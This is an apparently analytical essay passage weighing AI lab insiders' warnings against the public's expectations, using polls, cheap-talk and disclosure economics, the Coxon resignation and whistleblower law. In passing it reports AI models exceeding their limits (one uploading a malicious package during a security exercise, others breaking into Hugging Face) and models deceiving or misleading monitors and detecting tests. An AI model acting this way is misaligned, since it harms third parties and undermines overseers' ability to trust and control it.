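Park's Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes how the polls worked. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Half of them answered about 2027 and half about 2030. Anthropic polled its own staff and received 1,334 responses in total, with some from every department, and did not weight them. Depending on the question, 12 to 21 per cent of the adults answered "don't know", and the researchers left these answers out. Counting them would have lowered the 39 per cent to between 31 and 34 per cent. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

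These differences in method could explain a few points, but not a 52-point gap. The two groups also seem to reason similarly about the consequences. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues concluded that the groups probably differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in their theories of the labour market.

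Private evidence could be part of that experience, but the agreement about present abilities counts against some versions of this explanation. If employees' optimism came mainly from using unreleased models with abilities unknown to the public, they should have given higher ratings for what AI could already do. But they may have been thinking of public models, or have been careful not to reveal anything. The questions could also have missed important differences, since a model can get much better at research without reaching a Nobel Prize level.

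Insiders could also know more about how fast models are improving than about what they can do today. Two people might agree about what models can do now but disagree about what they will soon be able to do, because only one of them has seen, for example, early results from a new training method. The polls did not ask employees why they expected rapid progress, so we can't tell how many were relying on such results.

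Many of these insiders may have been extrapolating from their own work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. Somebody who had watched this happen in her own job could easily expect it to continue without ever having seen a confidential test result.

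Employees also differ from the public in training, interests and reasons for choosing their jobs. People who expect AI to transform science are more likely to apply to a company that is trying to make that happen. Similar gaps exist well beyond Anthropic. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told Wiblin in an interview that the public's worries about AI and experts' optimism were "night and day". Pew found its experts among authors and speakers at AI conferences, and many of them probably had no access to any company's unreleased models. Its surveys covered hopes and fears more than dates, so they show only that experts and the public can disagree widely without secret evidence.

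Public events may already be narrowing the gap between the public and staff. Park notes that when Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in September, the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery to be possible by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 per cent. Between the two polls, OpenAI told the press about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. Two polls are not enough to establish what caused the rise, but if the public keeps moving towards the staff's view as results come out, some of the original gap probably came from evidence the public did not yet have.

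None of this measures how dangerous insiders think AI is. An employee could expect Nobel-level discoveries by 2030 and look forward to them without fearing a loss of control, so the 91 per cent figure does not support the warnings of Mills's sources. It also does not separate staff who had seen unreleased results from those who had not. Anthropic polled every department, so it could compare researchers who work on unreleased models with salespeople who use the same public tools all day and joined at about the same time. If the salespeople were just as likely to expect a Nobel-level discovery, the secret results would probably explain little of the gap. A large difference would be harder to interpret, because researchers may have expected more of AI before they were hired.

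## Incentives to alarm and to reassure

Even an insider who has strong evidence and reads it correctly may have reasons to tell outsiders something different from what it shows. She may own shares in the company, run a team whose budget depends on the danger being serious, or want a law passed. Outsiders cannot check what she says about unreleased models, and she gives up almost nothing by saying it. Economists call such statements cheap talk and have worked out how much a sensible listener can still learn from them.

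### How much an uncheckable statement can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who knows something a hearer does not. The hearer listens and then makes a decision that affects them both. If the two want different decisions, the speaker in effect tells the hearer only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The further apart their interests are, the fewer and wider the ranges.

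In *Lecture 4*, notes for a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) works through a version simple enough to apply here. Applied to AI, it places the danger from a new model on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. An outsider wants regulation as strict as the danger warrants, so if the danger is 0.5, she wants regulation at 0.5. The insider knows the danger, but he wants regulation 0.1 stricter than she does. If she believed any exact figure he gave her, he would add 0.1 to the truth. She knows this, so she can't take his figures literally.

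He can still tell her roughly how great the danger is. Suppose he says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. She answers "low" with regulation at 0.15 and "high" with regulation at 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the danger is exactly 0.3, he wants regulation at 0.4, which is equally far from her two responses. He does better by saying "low" if the danger is lower than 0.3 and "high" if it is higher, so he has no reason to lie.

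In this version, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the gap between what the two people want, which limits how many ranges fit on the scale.

| Gap between what the insider and the outsider want | Most ranges he can distinguish |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

With only one range, his words convey nothing, and she should act on what she believed before he spoke. Economists call this babbling.

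An insider who wants strict regulation tells outsiders more when he reassures them than when he alarms them, because the ranges get wider as the danger rises. In the example, "low" means the danger is between 0 and 0.3, while "high" means it is anywhere from 0.3 to 1.

Comparisons can also be credible when the speaker is strongly biased. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to take one and doesn't care which. She gains nothing by recommending the worse one, so the buyer can believe her when she says which is better. Likewise, an insider who always wants the public to be more worried may still be believable when he says a model is better at hacking than at biology.

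### Why a motive does not reverse the message

A motive to say something regardless of the facts pushes its likelihood ratio towards 1. Take the careful employee from the earlier example, who raised the alarm 80 per cent of the time if his company could not contain its model and 20 per cent of the time if it could, a ratio of 4. Now suppose there is a probability m that he has a motive strong enough to make him raise the alarm whatever the tests showed. The ratio becomes

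(m + 0.8 × (1 − m)) / (m + 0.2 × (1 − m))

| Probability that his motive decides what he says | Likelihood ratio of his alarm | Credence of an outsider who began at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 21% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |

However strong the motive, the ratio never drops below 1, so the outsider's credence never drops below 20 per cent. A profit motive alone gives no reason to think that employees raise the alarm more often when a company's models are harmless than when they are dangerous. People who conclude that the models must be harmless because the company profits from alarm would have to assume this.

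Reassurance from the same employee would be much more informative. If he says that the company can contain its model, he must be speaking from the evidence, because his motive to alarm would not lead him to say that. The ratio is then 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, however likely he was to exaggerate. The outsider's credence would fall from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent.

### Who gains from which message

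Insiders do not all have the same motives, and most have some that pull each way.

| Speaker | Reasons to alarm | Reasons to reassure |
|---|---|---|
| Executives before a share sale | Make the product seem powerful; win rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow | Calm investors, customers and regulators |
| Staff with equity | Raise the company's value by making its models seem powerful | Avoid restrictions that would lower it |
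| Safety researchers | Win money and status for their own field | Show that their own safeguards work |
| People who have left | Justify leaving; attract attention or support for new work | Protect shares they still own and their chances of another job |
| Anonymous sources | Win an internal argument by bringing in outsiders | Defend colleagues or a project |

Executives have had the most obvious motives since 1 June 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share sale. In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, Stan (2026) noted that within about two weeks both companies had submitted draft registrations, released their most powerful models yet and warned publicly that AI was advancing too fast for regulation.

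Anonymous sources' incentives are hard to judge, because these sources can't become famous for what they tell a reporter but also lose no reputation if it proves false. A reporter who knows their names can check whether they were in a position to know what they claim, and can compare their accounts.

### Extinction as a sales pitch

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (October 2026), the communication scholar Michael Serazio accepted that the risks of AI may be real but argued that warnings about them also help to sell it. AI is enormously expensive and its business model is still speculative, he reasoned, so investors will get their money back only if people use it in every part of their thinking lives. People will do that only if they believe AI is extraordinarily capable, and nothing makes it sound more capable than the claim that it could end civilisation. Serazio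 wrote that a technology able to do that can surely handle work emails. He counted the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company, as part of this pitch, "intentional or not".

Some critics accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of exaggerating, both to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as the dominant companies (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

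But alarm also hurts a company that sells AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, described the government's power to shut Anthropic down as a problem for its share sale. Within about two days of Coxon's resignation, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. A company that publicly predicts a disaster also makes it easier for victims to argue in court that it knew of the danger and carried on.

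Officials restricted the models because of their capabilities, so some of these costs might have come anyway. But a company that only wanted to seem powerful had safer ways to do it, such as announcing mathematical proofs. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, a harsh critic of both companies, did not think money explained their behaviour either. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argued that they could stop building their most hazardous kind of AI agent with almost no effect on projected revenue. He guessed that they continued because of an ideology in which superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will either save the world or destroy it.

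The sales-pitch argument works best for vague warnings about future systems, which make the company's technology sound powerful without suggesting that anything is wrong with its current product. It works badly for specific admissions of failure. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a security exercise, and that 15 outside systems had installed it. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) also notes that the company withdrew its earlier explanation that its models had apparently believed they were in a simulation, conceding that it had been too confident. Some customers might be impressed by a story about a hacking model, but not by a botched test environment and a hasty conclusion.

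Serazio's argument is also limited because, as his phrase "intentional or not" indicates, it concerns how warnings affect buyers and investors. Their strength as evidence depends on whether people would give them if they were false. A researcher who says what she thinks provides equally good evidence whether or not it helps sales. Sales can still matter indirectly, because a company may hire, promote and publicise people whose honest opinions are good for business. Outsiders would then hear more alarm than the staff as a whole feel, which would make the number of warnings weaker evidence but would not weaken the details of any one of them.

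### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several leading companies published a joint statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk that capabilities would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Because competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

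A copy of the signatory list from that evening, in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330 and Google 191. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August.

Mowshowitz thought the letter showed that many employees were terrified of what might happen next. But most signatories risked little, because they were agreeing with their employers. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz also praised the wording because people could sign without thinking that the time to slow down had come, or accepting any particular view of the risks. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. People with very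 different estimates of the risk could therefore have signed.

The number who did not sign is no more informative. Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Trask's estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by that first evening, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Trask took the workforce sizes from LinkedIn, and many employees may not have heard of the letter yet. Anthropic's higher share does fit its history of recruiting people who were already worried.

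Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, both signed. Six weeks later Coxon quit his job over the danger. Readers of the list in July could not have distinguished him from a colleague who signed because everyone else on the team had.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He had been at Anthropic for four months and at OpenAI before that. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press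 but expressed fear in private.

In further posts quoted in ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was leaving the industry.

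Hubinger replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Two other safety researchers at the company also backed Coxon. Samuel Marks added that senior staff were the most concerned, and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The Next Web pointed out that Hubinger's estimate was personal, not a company forecast or a measurement.

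Both men limited their claims in ways the headlines mostly left out. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was low. He was worried about a superintelligence that might come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build ever more capable successors. Gonzales summarises a WIRED interview in which Coxon said he did not think Anthropic was cutting corners on safety, and called it "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. But he feared that competition would force Anthropic to take greater risks later.

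These concessions are probably the most reliable part of the episode. Coxon had resigned to sound an alarm, so he had good reason to report a scandal at Anthropic if he knew of one. That makes him easier to believe when he says he had not seen one, just as an employee with a bias toward reassurance is easier to believe when he admits a problem. Coxon also still owned shares in OpenAI, so he had no financial incentive to rank it below its rival.

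### What the resignation is evidence of

Unlike signing a letter, quitting means giving up a salary. A costly signal works when the act would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. Coxon and an insincere colleague would lose the same salary by resigning, but someone who thinks his work may help to kill everyone also has a strong reason to leave, so he will give up a salary that the colleague would keep.

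Coxon told Axios, in its *Scoop* (2026), that Anthropic's staff had to stay for six months before they owned any of their equity. He left two months too early and got none. Even a small grant might have been worth a lot, since the company was preparing a share sale that could value it at close to $2 trillion, but Axios did not report the size of his. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work, when they presumably already owned their shares.

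The signal has some weaknesses. He was giving up only four months of work at Anthropic, and a general belief that AI was immensely powerful could still raise the value of his OpenAI shares. He also got attention, as more than 100 million people saw his post within days, but he could hardly have counted on that. Mrinank Sharma's similar resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 had drawn about a million views in two days, and Jan Leike's from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. On balance, a stunt is an unlikely explanation.

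His sincerity is only limited evidence that he was right. Suppose 60 per cent of researchers in his position would come to believe in the danger if it were real, and 30 per cent would do so even if it were not, because they were worried when they arrived or because their colleagues persuaded them. His belief then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If his resignation removed every doubt about his sincerity, it would raise an outsider's credence in the danger from 20 per cent to 33 per cent at most. Giving up ten times as much money could not raise it further, because the size of the sacrifice is evidence only of his sincerity.

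Newport accepted that Anthropic's researchers were sincere but thought they were mistaken. He doubted that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own, because he thought the models' abilities were more uneven and limited than the companies' announcements implied. Coxon's sacrifice does not address this objection, and Coxon did not describe any unpublished result that might. When Axios asked him about the danger, he mentioned that models can detect when someone is testing them, and pointed to the summer's break-ins, which the companies had already disclosed.

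A single resignation is also less surprising than it seems. If Trask's LinkedIn figure is right, Anthropic had more than 5,500 staff that summer, and in a group that large somebody will probably be worried enough to leave even if the evidence is weak. The fact that most people stayed is weak evidence too, since Hubinger agreed with Coxon and kept his job. Hubinger gave up nothing comparable by staying, but shortly before his employer's share sale he admitted that the problem he was responsible for had no solution in sight. The admission was also an argument for giving his field more resources.

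The size of the public reaction adds nothing to the evidence. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) noted that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had left Google in 2023 to give much the same warning, as had several other people since. He attributed the stronger reaction in 2026 partly to growing hostility to data centres. He also described what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible, whether or not it is true, because people keep hearing it.

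### Statements that carry legal liability

Economic models of communication usually assume either that speakers can lie without penalty or that they cannot lie at all. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as the two ends of a continuum. What a company tells investors before a share sale falls between them, because the company can lie but risks a penalty. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company if its registration statement was materially false or misleading when it took effect, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

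Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a week later. A company can still correct the statement's text before the registration takes effect.

Claims about how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes can illustrate what liability adds. In June, as Nolan reported, the company published research arguing that Claude already wrote the large majority of the code it merged, and in August Willison put the share produced with its coding tool at 80 per cent. An outsider can't count the code herself, but she would have more reason to believe the 80 per cent figure if it appeared in a registration statement than in an interview. The figure would make the company look good, and investors who relied on it would have a strong complaint if it were false. The threat of a lawsuit would support only the figure,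 not any conclusion about how good the code was or how much of the research behind it Claude did.

The warnings in Anthropic's registration statement are weak evidence of danger, because companies list risks largely to protect themselves against lawsuits. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can sue if a company leaves out a danger, but they can hardly sue because it listed one that never happened. Careful lawyers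 would therefore include extinction even if they thought it very unlikely, so the likelihood ratio of such a warning is close to 1.

The warning would also have been difficult to leave out after September. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published two days after Coxon resigned, had already raised the question of how both companies' lawyers would deal with what the staff had been saying. The warning may therefore partly repeat Hubinger's, and outsiders should not count it as separate evidence.

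In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic had played down the danger. He found only brief mentions of existential risk in the filing, and he described recursive self-improvement, the source of Hubinger's fears, as the core of the company's business plan. The filing's mild tone is weak evidence that Hubinger is wrong, because a company selling shares would want to sound like a normal business whether or not he was right.

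If Anthropic had printed a probability of extinction, it would have been stating an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement is not untrue merely because it turns out to be wrong. Investors have to show that the company did not really hold the opinion, or that leaving out facts about its basis made it misleading.

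## Why the evidence is not shown, and what follows from that

Coxon resigned without describing any unpublished results, and Mills printed no log or transcript from her sources. A sceptic may conclude that insiders probably don't have strong evidence, because they would show it if they did. People reason the same way about a company that calls its model safe but does not publish the tests. Whether this reasoning is right depends on what the speaker would gain and lose by showing the evidence.

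### How silence can give the answer away

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom analysed a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more when the customer buys more. The salesman can report a fact, hide it or describe it vaguely, but he cannot misstate it, perhaps because the customer can test the product. In cheap talk, the hearer can check nothing. Milgrom proved that if the customer takes the salesman's motives into account, the salesman will reveal everything that matters to the purchase. The economist Sanford Grossman reached the same result at about the same time, by essentially the same argument.

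The proof is easiest to follow through an example with three possible test results. A company wants outsiders to believe it can contain its new model. Everyone knows it has run a test, but outsiders don't know the result. Anyone who saw the result would put the chance that containment works at 90 per cent if it was good, 40 per cent if it was middling and 20 per cent if it was bad. The three results are equally likely, so outsiders who drew no conclusion from the company's silence would put the chance at the average, 50 per cent.

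1. A company with a good result prefers 90 per cent to 50, so it publishes.
2. Outsiders realise this and expect a silent company to have a middling or bad result. Their estimate for it drops to 30 per cent.
3. A company with a middling result prefers 40 per cent to 30, so it publishes too.
4. Only companies with bad results are left, and outsiders put the chance for any silent company at 20 per cent.

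Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom also considered a customer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the customer should assume that every fact he left out is no better than the worst one he gave. Someone reading a launch announcement with six benchmark scores could likewise assume that any missing score is no better than the worst of the six.

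Real people are less suspicious than this. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had 324 people play a game in which one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and either showed it or kept quiet. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more for a higher guess, and the second earned more for an accurate one. About 95 per cent of players who drew a 4 or 5 showed it, but most of those who drew a 2 hid it. Hiding a 2 earned them more, because the guessers overestimated hidden numbers. Play reached the outcome Milgrom predicted only when people switched roles and learned the true number after every round. Outsiders rarely learn the result of a test that a company never published, so they are probably not suspicious enough when companies stay silent.

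### When showing is costly, or there may be nothing to show

Unravelling depends on two assumptions: that disclosure costs nothing, and that the audience knows the speaker has information (Jiang, 2025, *Disclosure models*). In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens when disclosure is costly, and in 1985 Ronald Dye worked out what happens when the speaker may have no information.

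Suppose that publishing the containment test would help competitors, and that this would hurt the company as much as losing 30 points of outsiders' confidence. A company with a good result would still publish it, because 90 less 30 is 60, which is more than the 50 per cent it could get if everyone stayed silent. A company with a middling result would stay silent, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 10 per cent, while a silent company gets 30. If the harm were equal to losing 70 points, nobody would publish even a good result, and outsiders would learn nothing from silence.

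Now suppose that publishing is free again, but half of all companies never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. Of 60 companies, 30 have no result, ten have good results, ten have middling results and ten have bad ones. The ten with good results publish. Outsiders cannot tell the other 50 apart, so they give each the group's average. With 50 per cent for the 30 untested companies, 40 for the ten with middling results and 20 for the ten with bad ones, that average is 42 per cent. A company with a middling result would get only 40 per cent by publishing, so it does better by staying silent.

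| Situation | Results that companies publish | Outsiders' credence that a silent company can contain its model |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free and everyone knows there is a result | Good and middling | 20% |
| Publishing costs 30 points | Good | 30% |
| Half of companies have no result | Good | 42% |
| Publishing costs 70 points | None | 50% |

A company may also stay silent because it is unsure whether its audience will welcome a result. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) models this uncertainty and finds that a cautious company may keep quiet about results that part of its audience would like, because silence makes the company's payoff depend less on what the audience wants. For example, evidence that an unreleased model is extremely capable might please investors but lead officials to restrict the model, as they restricted Fable 5.

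Jin and colleagues mention two further reasons from earlier research. A seller may hold back good news because sharing it would mean having to explain its silence later, when the news is bad. Or it may avoid collecting the data so that nobody can ask for it. An AI company can truthfully say it has no worrying results if it never ran the tests that might have produced them.

### What publication would cost an AI company or its staff

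Trade secrets give companies a reason to withhold both good and bad results. A full transcript may reveal to competitors how a company trains its models or sets up its tests, and even a capability score reveals what is achievable. California's lawmakers accepted this reason. The final version of the state's AI safety law lets companies redact trade secrets from their safety reports, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

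Some results are also dangerous to publish. A log of a model breaking into a widely used program shows attackers how to do it again. This danger often falls with time, because the log is much less useful to attackers once the program's maintainers have fixed the flaw. Outsiders should therefore read little into a company withholding the log in the week it announces the discovery, and more into the company still withholding it a year later. Instructions for making a biological weapon, however, would not become safer with time.

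Neither reason is a strong one for withholding simple totals. A company could report that a model misled its monitors in 12 of 400 runs without revealing how the model did so or how the company trained it. If the company publishes totals for tests that went well but not for tests of deception, that omission is more suspicious than a missing transcript.

Employees face different risks. Some Google DeepMind staff in London have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google even after they leave, according to *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, 2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. Google said that it does not enforce the clause against former employees and has removed it from contracts for new employees. Staff want it removed from existing contracts too. One employee thought that if Google could not enforce the clause,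 its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (quoted from the Post in Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). A clause like this can keep people quiet even if no court would uphold it, since few employees want to test it in court.

Insiders may also fear for their jobs. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, her former colleagues can't easily tell either, and some of them will conclude that objecting is risky.

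The uncertainty Dye describes about what a speaker knows is also greater with employees than with companies. A company knows the results of its own tests, but an employee may never have seen them, as Vendrov's memories of silos at Anthropic suggest. An employee's silence could just mean that she works on something else.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-known case of a company paying for silence came to light in 2024. Kokotajlo, who a year later wrote the AI Futures Project's essay on secret AI development, left OpenAI that April because he had lost hope that it would handle very advanced AI responsibly. He described his departure in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. His exit papers contained a secret non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. If he refused to sign, OpenAI could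 take away equity he had already earned.

Sayidali and colleagues put the equity at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo's interviewer understood it to be most of what he owned. He and his wife decided he should not sign, which left him free to tell people about the clause. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who saw the agreement, reported that it lasted for life and that even admitting it existed would break it. The press coverage was much angrier than Kokotajlo had expected. OpenAI changed its policy and let him keep the equity, and as far as he could tell, its standard exit papers no longer contained such a clause.

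Before the story broke, some people had guessed that there was a gag agreement, because former employees would not say whether they had signed one. Someone who had signed nothing could have said so. Outsiders could infer from the silence that an agreement existed, but not what it was stopping people from saying.

Because a clause against criticism does not forbid praise, it can make silence evidence that a former employee saw something alarming, the opposite of what the sceptic infers. Suppose that half of the former employees who saw nothing alarming would say so if a journalist asked, while those who did see something alarming would have to stay silent. Silence would then be twice as likely from somebody who had seen something alarming as from somebody who had not. An outsider who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a particular person had seen something alarming should raise it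 to 33 per cent when he declines to comment. If he dislikes journalists, or has also promised not to discuss his work at all, the ratio is closer to 1 and the outsider's estimate should rise less.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the signatories objected that broad secrecy terms kept them from speaking about the dangers they saw. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because these mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets,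 but asked them not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed.

### What the law lets employees disclose

California has since given employees some of this through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects two groups differently. Any employee may report that a company has broken the law, including SB 53's own rules against materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A smaller group, whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report dangers that break no law. Nobody yet knows how large this group is. It might include everyone who works on information security or only part of a safety team.

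The danger must be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading its developer's control. LawAI worries that employees will stay silent because they cannot tell whether an uncertain risk is large enough.

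The cover stories that Mills's sources described might fall under a different part of the law, which requires companies to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. If the cover stories appeared in ordinary internal use and met that standard, the company would have to report them, and any employee could report the company if it didn't.

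*California § 1107.1* (2025), the labour code section with the new protections, forbids contracts that stop the smaller group from making these reports. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though she can also win damages.

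Congress was considering broader protections in 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal because employees would not have to show that a disaster was likely or that anyone had broken the law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

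| Measure | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and existing California law | All employees | Violations of the law | A manager, a colleague able to investigate, or a government agency |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks, legal or not | A manager, a similar colleague able to investigate, the state attorney general, or a federal authority |
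| Grassley's bill (proposed) | AI employees | Substantial and specific dangers, and violations | People inside the company and authorities outside it |
| Defence bill amendment (proposed) | AI employees and contractors | Nearly the same as Grassley's bill | Nearly the same as Grassley's bill |

Other federal proposals could weaken California's rules. A House draft from June would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft from September would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In Britain, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised in November to free victims of crime or workplace harassment from non-disclosure agreements. The former Facebook executive Sarah Wynn-Williams urged him to make the change retrospective, and said that insiders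 worried about AI needed protection too (Bot Mutiny, *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective*, 2026).

SB 53 does not explicitly protect an employee who shows a log to the public, even when the danger is imminent. If she reports the danger to the authorities, outsiders may not find out, because SB 53 exempts both her report and the company's incident reports from the state's public records law. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell an employee who has made every disclosure the law protects from one who has nothing to report.

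This secrecy also limits what outsiders can infer from a company's silence. *No news is good news* uses an economic model of companies that face lawsuits for hiding bad news. It found that investors can come to treat silence as a good sign, since a company with bad news has a reason to admit it early. SB 53 gives companies a similar reason to report incidents, but they report to officials, so the public cannot treat silence as a good sign.

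### When silence should lower an outsider's credence

An outsider can decide what to infer from silence by estimating how likely the speaker would be to show the evidence if it existed. Suppose a company has announced that it tested whether its new model can escape, but has not published the result. The outsider thinks that the company could easily publish a favourable result and would do so 90 per cent of the time, but that it would say nothing about an unfavourable one. Silence is then ten times as likely after an unfavourable result as after a favourable one. If she first thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the result was favourable, she should now put it at about 9 per cent.

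An employee's contract may forbid her to describe an unfavourable result. She would lose her job and perhaps her equity if she showed it, so the outsider thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that she would. The likelihood ratio of her silence is then 0.98, which lowers a credence of 20 per cent that such a result exists to 19.7 per cent. If she says that the company cannot contain its model but does not produce the log, the sceptic's inference from the missing log is just as weak. In the earlier example, an employee's alarm with a likelihood ratio of 4 raised the outsider's credence from 20 to 50 per cent. Allowing for the missing log lowers it to 49.5 per cent.

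The sceptic's inference is therefore strongest against a company that wants to reassure people and weakest against the employees sceptics most often use it on.

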